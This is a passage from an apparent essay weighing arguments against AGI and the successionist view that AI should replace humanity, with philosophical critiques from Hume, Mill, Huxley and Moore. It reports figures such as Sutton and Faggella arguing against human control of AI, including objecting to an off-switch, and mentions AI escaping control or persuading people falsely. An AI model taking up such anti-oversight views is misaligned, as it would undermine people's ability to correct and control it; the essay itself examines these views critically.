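Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures in which AI goes well by its makers' standards. Majorities still disliked these futures, with 59% rejecting living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanting humans to make all major decisions. Fifty-eight percent said they would press a button that would stop AI from advancing.

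Using a chatbot to plan a holiday is not agreeing to a superintelligence, though a supporter of AGI can argue that people consent through what they do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. However, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. The polls leave little doubt that most Americans have not agreed to AGI on its present terms. They don't measure the views of the other 95% of humanity, and people may change their minds about a technology once they have seen it.

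### Dignity, work and meaning

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching). It marked 135 years since *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the conditions of industrial workers. According to *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* (Piro, 2026), Leo XIV describes humanity as choosing between a new Tower of Babel and a city in which God and people live together. He warns that new forms of dehumanisation may overshadow human dignity, and says that "no machine will ever be able to replace" humanity in its splendour (LaPresse, 2026).

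The argument assumes that a person's worth does not depend on ability. Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary* (2026) lists limitations, vulnerability and relationships among what the encyclical regards as authentic expressions of humanity. On this view, an AGI that outperformed everyone would not lower anyone's worth. This makes it harder to use the encyclical against AGI, because if no machine can take people's dignity away, it is unclear what they have to fear from a more capable one. Presumably the answer is that people can keep their dignity and still suffer treatment that ignores it, as slaves did. A society that values people for their output might treat them very badly once machines produce more. Piro's headline sums up the Pope's message as a demand that AI serve humanity and not concentrate power, which sets conditions for AI but does not rule it out.

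The philosopher Shannon Vallor reaches some similar conclusions without relying on religion. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares current AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already written and done. She worries less that machines will become like people than that people will come to see themselves as inferior machines. Talk of "superhuman" AI encourages this if it reduces being human to performing tasks. She also argues that moral judgment is a skill that people acquire and keep by using it. A manager who lets software decide whom to dismiss may lose the ability to make that decision well, even if the software's choices are good. One reply is that people often give up skills, such as reading paper maps, and rarely regret it. Vallor's argument is strongest for the skills people need to judge the machine's work, because people who lose those skills also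 lose the ability to notice its mistakes.

Most people would feel the change in their work. In the Blue Rose survey that Teslo describes, 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Those who rejected it might value work itself, or they might not trust anyone to pay them without it. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti looks at a larger Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans and concludes that people want the gains from AI to be shared broadly and equally. If income is the main worry, redistribution would address much of it, but would also create the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

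There is also plenty of evidence that people can live well without being the best at something or being paid for it. Chess is flourishing decades after computers became unbeatable, and many people enjoy retirement. But retired people often find meaning in looking after grandchildren or helping neighbors, who need them. If an AGI were a better carer, teacher and friend than any person, people might not be needed at all, and neither chess nor retirement shows whether they could live well that way.

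### Minds that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to AI because AI systems themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. There is no generally accepted theory of what makes a system conscious, so developers might unintentionally create a mind that suffers and never find out. Software is also easy to copy, so one suffering system could become millions. Metzinger fears an explosion of suffering on a scale that biological evolution never produced.

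Metzinger proposes four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that experiences seem to belong to someone. Some of its states must feel bad. And it must be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as its own and can't distance itself from them. Research might identify a safe way to prevent suffering by leaving out one of these conditions, so he allows that better knowledge could end the moratorium before 2050 or extend it beyond then.

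Metzinger's proposed moratorium applies to AGI only if building it knowingly risks creating consciousness. Intelligence and consciousness may be separable, and a system that did all intellectual work without feeling anything could not suffer. Some philosophers think AGI would probably be conscious, while others think no digital computer can be. Another reply is that artificial minds might be happy, in which case a ban would prevent a great deal of joy. Metzinger gives priority to preventing suffering. Someone who agrees with him can argue that not creating a happy mind deprives no one, whereas creating a suffering mind harms it. Someone who weighs joy and suffering equally would need to know which is more likely, and nobody currently does.

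### AGI as a poor research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't claim that AGI is dangerous or that it is close. They argue that it is a bad target for AI research, because it encourages six mistakes that they call traps:

- *Illusion of consensus.* Researchers use the term "AGI" as though they agreed on a goal, when they mean quite different things by it.
- *Supercharging bad science.* It is hard to test a claim about something so vague. A team can run an experiment and decide afterwards that the result was progress towards AGI.
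- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Any definition of intelligence involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having, but researchers often present theirs as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery.* A goal can win because of money, luck or available hardware. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question why economic value should direct a science.
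- *Generality debt.* Developers who promise a system that can do anything put off deciding what it is for, and so how anyone should test it.
- *Normalized exclusion.* The people whose lives or professions AGI would change have little part in setting the goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of a single grand one, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people affected. They also discuss the natural reply, which is to define AGI better. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this helps, but think AGI's appeal is that it offers one unifying vision, which they want the field to give up. They also think the term has become so loaded that careful definitions won't prevent hype.

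Events since 2025 have weakened part of this case by making it hard to dismiss the companies' ambitions as hype. Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. But the goal is no clearer, and whether AGI has arrived still depends on the definition.

The critique also conflicts with the argument that AGI would escape human control. People who fear losing control need AGI to be real and definite enough for governments to recognise and forbid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term's vagueness lets interested parties project utopias or dystopias onto it and then ask for more power and resources. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a sharper version of this complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticising technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people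 who can keep everyone safe from it. On this view, dire warnings about AGI can advertise the companies that build it.

The two camps could still support some of the same policies. Both would prefer systems that do specific, useful jobs, which is close to Aguirre's Tool AI. They would disagree about a treaty against AGI, which one camp might consider urgent and the other might see as a ban on something nobody has defined. Both could also be right, since a badly defined goal can still lead to something dangerous.

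### Permanent bans and delays

These objections differ in what would have to change before the objector would accept AGI. Teslo's argument about self-determination leads to a permanent ban on any system that would take over the direction of society, since no improvement in the system's judgment or kindness would answer it. The argument does not rule out an AGI that people could always overrule. Vallor's argument applies to particular uses. It gives a reason to keep certain decisions in human hands indefinitely, much as Weizenbaum wanted, but is compatible with building AGI for other purposes.

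The risk of concentrated power is a reason to delay AGI until institutions exist that could stop its owners from ruling everyone else. The encyclical's demand that AI serve humanity also sets a condition that developers could in principle meet. The objection that the public has not consented supports a delay until people have a real opportunity to decide, though they might refuse then and continue to refuse. Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, and both that date and the moratorium's scope depend on what researchers learn about consciousness.

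Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. It supports a delay if laws and constitutions can protect people whom nobody needs, because those protections could be put in place first. But if being needed is the only protection that lasts, it supports a permanent ban on systems that could replace people in nearly all work. Kulveit and colleagues do not settle this. They suggest measuring and strengthening human influence, and say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing its decline. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument supports neither a ban nor a delay, since researchers could follow their advice now by choosing different goals, without any law against AGI.

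## The view that humanity should not hinder the growth of intelligence

Successionists think AI may or should take humanity's place, and some conclude that nobody has the right to slow its arrival. They don't assume, as most opponents of AGI do, that it would be bad if humans died out or lost control of their future. Their view is older than the computer, and its supporters have given several quite different reasons for it.

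### From steam engines to effective accelerationism

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", described machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed animals as animals had followed plants. Butler wrote that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, so small watches might one day drive bulky clocks to extinction. He thought people were creating their own successors, which would surpass them in power and self-control and would never feel jealousy, greed or guilt. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, but they would probably be more comfortable than before, because the machines would need people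 to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

Butler reached the opposite conclusion to today's successionists. He called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that anyone who thought this impossible was proving that humans were already slaves. The letter is at least partly a joke, and it is hard to know how much he meant. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for similar reasons. His reassurance that machines would treat people kindly holds only until machines can reproduce without people, and he noted that people were already using machines to make machines.

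According to Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw all of cosmic history as an unstoppable rise towards more complex and powerful intelligence. He believed that technological civilisation was building a kind of planetary brain. He regarded even the First World War, which he saw from the trenches, as a growth spurt in this process, so it is hard to think of an event that his view would not count as progress.

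The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea into AI research with *Mind Children* (1988), in which he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which came to use carbon compounds as tools until those compounds could reproduce without the clay. Moravec thought something similar was happening to humans. People carry a growing body of knowledge and technology, and he thought machines would eventually be able to carry it without them. He called these machines humanity's children, and expected people to benefit from their work for a while and then fade away like aged parents. He suggested that individuals could avoid this by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer.

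In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with trillions of times the capacity of a human brain. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next stage in the development of the universe, while "Terrans" would want to prevent this because nobody could guarantee that artilects would leave humanity alive. He expected the war to kill billions of people later this century, and few successionists have been so open about the harm their project might do. De Garis leans towards the Cosmists, but he thinks the Terrans' fear is reasonable and that they would have a strong motive to attack first.

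Eric Dietrich argues in essays such as *Homo Sapiens 2.0* that humans evolved to be cruel and that education can't remove this cruelty. He therefore proposes that people build machines with only the better parts of human nature and then leave the planet to them.

By the 2010s the idea had reached the leaders of large companies. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, describes how Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, gives a fuller account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He recalls Page saying that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Page has said little about this in public,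 so his view is known mainly from Musk and Tegmark.

In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing anonymously as Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He draws on a theory that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it. Life does this better than rock, and an advanced civilisation does it better than bacteria. Verdon infers that physics favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. According to Vox, he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and has written of its having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't mind whether intelligence runs on cells or chips.

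### Control and replacement

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, distinguishes two kinds of successionism. *Control successionism* is the view that AI should steer the future instead of humans. *Experiential successionism* is the view that a world of AI systems, with no humans or other organic life to experience anything, could be good and might even be better than a human one.

A person can hold either view without the other. A benevolent AI might govern a world full of happy people, who would have lost control but would still be the ones whose lives mattered. Humans might also stay in charge of a civilisation in which most of the happy beings were digital. Consciousness is crucial to experiential successionism, because machines that felt nothing would have no good experiences. It matters much less to control successionism, because a system that felt nothing might still govern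 well.

Laine has some sympathy for a mild form of control successionism. Provably incorruptible AI systems, for example, might allow forms of government that can't work when every official is human. He objects to the stronger idea that humans should not make judgments about the future at all, or even about their own lives. The AI company employee in Teslo's essay on handover, who wanted people to survive, was at most a reluctant control successionist.

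Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "successionism" obscures a larger group. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of new machines displacing humanity but want to become something other than human themselves, by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres's examples include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain after his death, and Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

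Torres accepts that someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting ordinary humans to disappear, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres considers coexistence implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. On this argument, the coexistence view leads to human extinction whether or not its supporters intend it.

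The complaint about the label is fair. Moravec's brain surgery would also replace humans as they now are, and an appeal to evolution can support it just as easily. At the New York symposium that Samuel attended for Vox in September 2025, one biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. But Torres's claim that coexistence would fail is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and it is weak evidence of what Altman or Amodei wants. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. People who choose to change themselves are also in a very different position from people whom machines displace. The astronomer Milan Ćirković calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false in *The penalty of Adams* (2026),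 a review of two books critical of these movements.

A remark by Musk shows how easily these positions are confused. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as a wish to replace humanity, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Musk had earlier said that almost all intelligence would be digital but that biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop". This suggests that he expected some humans to remain. The post does not make clear whether he wants them to have any say.

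### Richard Sutton: from replication to design

Richard Sutton is probably the most distinguished scientist who openly welcomes succession. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about succession in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton described four stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on planets, and life is now producing designed beings. He thinks the last change is so important because all living things today are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designer who understood intelligence could change it deliberately and quickly, and designed minds could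 then design others. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of bringing this about.

Sutton's account doesn't fit present AI very well. Developers can't reliably tell what aims their systems have acquired in training, so they are much like the parents he describes, who can make a mind but can't explain it. Sutton can answer this because he considers today's large language models a dead end and expects researchers to understand intelligence eventually. But then the achievement he wants people to be proud of hasn't happened yet, and someone who shared his view could consistently ask companies to wait until they understand what they are building.

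Sutton also compares AI systems to children. He told Patel that people can choose to regard them as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He made the same comparison when speaking to the author David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay appears in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

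Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since people would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though the Nazis were human. Similarly, someone who wanted change in Russia in the 1900s would have had good reason to ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Patel suggested that people should treat AI as good parents treat children, giving it sound values such as honesty without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, but accepted that teaching general principles might make good outcomes more likely.

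He was more worried about people trying to control too much. He warned against the "entitlement" of thinking that humans should always have things their way because they were here first, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's way. He said most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons and would do better to concentrate on their own lives and families. He also thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him more open to change than someone satisfied with it.

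The charge of aggression applies to both sides. A company that builds humanity's successor also imposes its preferred future on everyone, and that is harder to reverse than a government's pause. Sutton went on to say that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he called a very important point, but he did not say whose agreement it would take. If everyone on Earth must agree, succession will probably never happen. If a majority is enough, the Blue Rose survey suggests that Americans have not agreed so far. If only the builders need to agree, the condition protects nobody else. On any reading that protects the public, Sutton's condition is a reason not to go ahead yet. It is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Price, because people whom AIs wiped out are very unlikely to have agreed to it.

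### Daniel Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises symposia on the subject, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to have it, instead of humanity, decide how life develops from then on. The definition comes from a 2025 Wired report on his San Francisco symposium, and the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces part of that report. Faggella told Wired's reporter that the event was about the transition to posthuman life, not AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

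A worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience without limit. According to Vox, Faggella explained the first condition at the New York symposium by describing consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as a torch that currently carries it. A better torch might carry the flame much further. The second condition comes from "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza and uses for all the powers by which living things survive and act, from claws to language. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the writer David Shapiro, who once believed in succession himself, finds the idea rather mystical and interprets potentia as something like the spark of life. He understands Faggella to mean that humans have a duty to create a superior species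 and then step aside.

These conditions make a reckless race to AGI look worse than no AGI at all. If the winner built a brilliant machine that felt nothing, and the machine displaced humanity, the flame would go out. Faggella seems to recognise this. At the San Francisco event he called the present race reckless, and he told Wired that his group was, if anything, in favor of slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction. He also hosts an interview series on governing AGI. One episode, *Connor Leahy*, is subtitled "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race", though hosting a critic of the race does not mean Faggella agrees with him.

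Faggella could therefore support a long halt, even though he is a successionist. There is no accepted test for consciousness, so nobody could currently show that a system met even his first condition. He could not accept a permanent ban, or a future in which AI only ever served people. He also doesn't make clear who would decide that a successor was worthy. His definition refers to what "you" would gladly prefer, but people disagree about what they value, and a sufficiently capable system might persuade them that it was worthy when it wasn't.

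### Five separate arguments

Successionists tend to combine several arguments. Sutton, for example, appeals to cosmic history, parenthood and the unimportance of human DNA, and also gives a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. These arguments should be considered separately because they have different implications for a halt.

*Nature's direction.* Life began with single cells and went on to produce nervous systems, language and science. Each development made possible goods, such as music, that nothing alive beforehand could have understood. If an early creature had stopped this process to protect its own position, it would have prevented almost everything people now care about. Humans may likewise be unable to appreciate what would come after them, and they have no special reason to think the process should end with them. The argument assumes only that the pattern will continue,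 not that nature is wise or kind. It underlies the evolution objection, and it is the only one of the five arguments in which the wrong consists of obstructing the process.

*The greater value of future minds.* Many people think that a dog's life matters more than an ant's because a dog can experience more. AI minds might be capable of far richer experiences than any human's, and they might live for billions of years in places where humans can't. If so, the good in their lives could exceed everything in human history, and preventing them from existing would be an enormous loss. De Garis and Faggella rely most on this argument, which depends on whether AI systems can be conscious and whether it is bad to prevent happy lives from beginning. It also gives successionists a reason to be careful, because a delay of some decades would matter very little over billions of years, while populating the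 universe with machines that felt nothing would lose nearly all the value they hope for.

*Parenthood.* People accept that their children will replace them, and usually see this as a continuation rather than an end. Shared genes can't be the whole reason, since adopted children are just as much their parents' heirs. AI systems have learned from what humans have written, so they might also carry on something of humanity. At the New York symposium, a researcher from an AI company cheerfully told Vox's reporter that he would accept human extinction for this reason. A defender can add that humans ten thousand years from now might resemble people today no more than AI systems do, which makes it harder to explain why the biological line should come first. Even if all this is right, the comparison does little to show that halting AGI development would be wrong. Parents may decide when or whether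 to have children, and they do not wrong a child by waiting. The comparison would apply better to switching off a conscious AI that already existed.

*Anti-speciesism.* In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" for giving animals' interests less weight because of their species. Page's complaint against Musk extends this idea to machines. If an AI could feel pain exactly as a person does, it would be arbitrary to ignore its pain because its mind ran on silicon. This is a strong argument for treating conscious AI systems well, but it doesn't show that humans should build them or give way to them. A person can believe that a dog's pain matters as much as the same pain in a human without believing that humans should give way to dogs. Page would also need the argument about greater value to conclude that AI should succeed humans.

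The argument from inevitability is that if companies and countries can't agree to stop, someone will eventually build AI systems more capable than people, and those systems will acquire power. Opponents would then do better to influence what kind of successor humanity gets. If this is true, trying to halt development would be futile, but it wouldn't follow that a halt was wrong or that succession was good. Butler thought machine supremacy was only a question of time, and he still wanted to destroy the machines.

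The arguments can also conflict. If succession is certain, nobody has a duty to bring it about. Valuing AI systems as humanity's children makes their origin matter, but the argument from greater value would apply equally to a better mind from another planet. A successionist who condemns favoring one's own kind also can't easily appeal to that preference as a reason to love AI.

### Why the idea spreads

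Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has tried to explain why people come to believe in succession, leaving aside whether they are right. He starts from the fact that ideas often spread because they relieve discomfort. Many people who develop AI know the argument that it could be catastrophic and also want to think of themselves as good, which is uncomfortable. Successionism relieves that discomfort by presenting the catastrophe as a noble achievement and the developers as heroes.

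Kulveit thinks other pressures also draw people to successionism. People feel sad about becoming obsolete and dread extinction, and they would rather be on the winning side of history. After two centuries of rising prosperity, they also expect good things from technology. He thinks developers more often cope in ways other than successionism, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first. He adds that AI systems may help soft versions of successionism spread, because a chatbot that talks about its own consciousness or a partnership between humans and machines can win users' sympathy.

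Some readers replied that this kind of explanation fits almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that believing in AI catastrophe is appealing partly because it feels like possessing an important secret. If that doesn't refute the case for AI risk, Kulveit's explanation doesn't refute successionism. Kulveit responded that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer, so they are likely to choose the one that suits them. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind.

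The critics are right that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and Kulveit, who considers successionism false and dangerous, gives other arguments against it. His explanation is still useful for judging testimony. If people who build AI for a living say that being replaced by it would be wonderful, their confidence is weak evidence, as a tobacco executive's confidence in cigarettes would be, though their arguments could still be sound. The explanation can't easily account for Butler's forecast or Teilhard's hopes, since neither man was building a machine that might replace him.

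### How many people hold the view

There is little reliable evidence about how common successionism is. Vox's report describes it as highly influential and no longer fringe, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks involved in US policy attended the New York symposium. But attendees didn't necessarily agree with the organiser, and some preferred to call themselves transhumanists. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which, if roughly true, means that successionism is rare.

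Most of the other evidence for the view's influence concerns e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of this shows that these men want AI to replace humanity. People can support e/acc because they want faster growth and less regulation, and Altman's post reads like a joke.

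Press coverage can make the group look larger and more sinister than it is. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes people who are "pretty okay" with humanity's replacement, a milder attitude than the headline suggests. The headline also uses the word "secretly", but Sutton's views aren't secret. Shapiro, writing in November 2026, describes the supporters as a "growing, but still small, chorus". Teslo's much larger estimate for the AI safety community measures support for handing over control, not acceptance of a world without humans.

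Even a small group could have a large effect if its members built the most advanced systems. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, a writer who takes an anthropologist's approach to studying AI developers argues that their personal beliefs are unusually influential because so few people have the skills to build frontier AI. She also finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance while prominent figures disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

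## Whether what evolution produces is therefore good

Even if successionists are right that intelligence has grown for billions of years and that AGI would continue the trend, the evolution objection still needs a reason why people ought not to prevent AGI. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about inferring what ought to happen from what does happen, and they have found several different problems with such inferences.

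### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), complained that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without warning, start telling people what they ought to do. He wanted them to explain the change, because he could not see how a claim about what ought to be could follow from claims about what is. "This milk is sour" does not by itself show that nobody ought to drink it. The conclusion needs another premise, such as that people ought not to make themselves ill. That premise is too obvious to need stating, but less obvious premises can also go unstated.

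For example, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* whether people should halt the growth of machine intelligence, and answer with "an unequivocal no". They argue that natural systems evolve to increase the flow of energy, that life keeps becoming more complex, and that a halt would therefore contradict the nature of life. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that a halt would be wrong. They also argue that systems which stop adapting die out, and that AI could reduce civilisation's waste heat. This second argument does have a moral premise, that civilisation should survive, and nearly everyone shares it. But it also depends on whether a halt would endanger civilisation, and Zhu and Zhu themselves warn that unconstrained AI growth could overheat the planet.

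Hume's point shows only that the evolution objection needs a moral premise, which a defender is free to supply. In one of Hume's own examples, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling eventually overtops and kills its parent. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to that parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume used the example to argue that people can't discover wrongness by reasoning about the relations between things. So the fact that offspring displace their parents throughout nature can't show whether or not people should build successors that might displace them.

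### Two meanings of "nature"

The missing premise could be that people ought to follow nature. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Nature* (1874) that "nature" has two main meanings and that the advice to follow it fails under both.

"Nature" can mean everything that exists and happens, including whatever people do. Someone who swallows poison follows the laws of nature just as closely as someone who eats dinner. Nobody can help following nature in this sense, so recommending it is pointless. A government that closed every AI laboratory would obstruct the companies, but it would still be following nature.

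"Nature" can also mean whatever happens without human design. In that sense AGI is unnatural, since thousands of engineers are working to produce it. Mill added that following nature in this sense would rule out nearly all useful activity, because ploughing fields, wearing clothes and putting up lightning rods all interfere with what would otherwise happen. He also thought nature was a terrible model for conduct, because it kills everyone, often after long suffering, and a person who imitated it would be the wickedest person alive.

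A defender can reply that neither meaning is the right one, and that the nature that matters is a long trend from cells to brains to science, including human technology. On this view, building AGI would continue the trend and a halt would work against it, even though people would be responsible for both. This reply avoids Mill's dilemma, but it picks out one trend among many. The universe is also expanding and cooling, and nobody thinks people have a duty to help it cool. Mill had noticed that people choose the parts of nature that suit them and treat them as a guide to everything else. Someone who chooses the growth of intelligence needs a reason other than that it is a trend.

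Religion might give people a reason to respect where evolution is going, if God directs it, as a Jesuit like Teilhard could believe. But Mill argued that if natural evils were God's means to good ends, it would be impious to cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. The believer would also have to know that God wants people to build AGI rather than show restraint. Pope Leo XIV, who shares Teilhard's religion, warns of a new Tower of Babel.

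Some of the appeal of following nature comes from ambiguous words. Guillaume Verdon moves from the claim that physics favors the growth of intelligence to the advice, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, that people should follow the "will of the universe". In physics, "favors" only means "makes more likely". A pair of dice favors a total of seven over a total of two, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to roll sevens. Mill made the same complaint about the word "law", which can mean a description of what happens, as in the law of gravity, or a rule about what people should do, as in a law against theft. A reader of Verdon's notes replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things.

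### Spencer and Huxley

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made the most ambitious attempt to connect evolution with morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, he believed that planets, living things, societies and art all follow one law, by which simple, uniform things develop into complex ones with many different but connected parts. He thought conduct evolved too, and that the most evolved conduct would let people live full lives without preventing others from doing so. He expected this to become possible as war gave way to trade and mutual help. Michael Ruse notes in *Evolutionary Ethics* (1988) that professional philosophers were never enthusiastic about this approach, but Spencer made it popular in Britain and even more so in the United States.

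Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", was a utilitarian who thought happiness was the ultimate aim and strong individual rights were the best way to achieve it. Many people remember him as wanting the strong to crush the weak, which is quite wrong according to the encyclopedia. He expected evolution to help because people would come to approve of whatever gave pleasure, their children would inherit that approval as an instinct, and societies that respected everyone's freedom would outlast the rest. Biologists have since rejected this kind of inheritance, and by the end of his life Spencer was much less confident that industrial societies would avoid war.

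Even Spencer did not rely on evolution alone. He accepted that more evolved conduct is better only if life brings more pleasure than pain, and he took seriously the question of whether evolution had been a mistake. A successionist who followed him would have to ask whether anyone would be happy in the world that AGI produced.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked evolutionary ethics in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He agreed that moral feelings had evolved but argued that immoral ones had too, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He also thought people misread "fittest" as "best". The fittest organisms are only those that suit their surroundings, and if the northern hemisphere froze again, they might be lichens and the microbes that turn snow red. Huxley argued that moral progress means resisting the "cosmic process" at every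 step, so that society helps as many people as possible to survive instead of leaving them to compete for survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Herbert Spencer* treats his attack on the "gladiatorial theory of existence" as aimed at Spencer, though the phrase fits Spencer's ideal of peaceful cooperation rather badly.

Huxley's call to combat the cosmic process goes further than his argument supports. If evolution's direction gives people no reason to follow it, it also gives them no reason to oppose it. Parents' love for their children evolved, for example, and that is no reason to resist it. Huxley does show that people may interfere with evolution when they have good grounds, as hospitals do when they save people who would otherwise have died, but supporters of a halt to AGI development still have to provide those grounds.

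### Moore's open question

A defender might try to meet Hume's demand for a moral premise by defining "good" as "more evolved", which would make it true by definition that anything more evolved is good. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no such definition can work, because it still makes sense to ask whether the thing it describes is good. Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" knows that a bachelor is unmarried, but someone who understands both "more evolved" and "good" can still ask whether a more evolved creature is good. So the two terms mean different things, and would do so even if every more evolved creature happened to be good.

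Moore called the mistake the naturalistic fallacy, and people now use his phrase for almost any argument from nature to morality. But Hume's point was about inference, and Moore's was about the meaning of "good". Neither shows that nature is a bad guide, because someone could accept both and still hold, as a separate moral belief, that whatever evolution produces is good. Arguing against that belief requires examples like Mill's hurricanes and plagues, in which nature produces something plainly bad.

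The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that some philosophers still build on Moore's argument while others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. One common criticism is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People once had to ask whether water was H₂O, even though the two are the same substance, and goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. But a defender of evolution would need evidence that being more evolved is what makes things good, just as chemists needed evidence that water is H₂O. Huxley's example seems to count against this, since lichens would be the fittest organisms in a frozen Europe but not obviously the best.

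Moore also considered what evolution could contribute to ethics if nobody used it to define "good". Evolution may have brought improvement on the whole, he argued, but people can know this only if they can already tell which changes were improvements, so they can't use evolution to find out. He also denied that evolution, in the sense of progress, is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law because certain conditions always produce certain results. The rise of humans was a historical episode that depended on particular conditions, and under different ones the same law could lead to human extinction. If he is right, halting AGI would not break any law of nature, because none requires intelligence to keep growing. Moore accepted that studying evolution can help people learn what is achievable and how to achieve it. For example, doctors who know how bacteria evolve resistance can use antibiotics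 more wisely.

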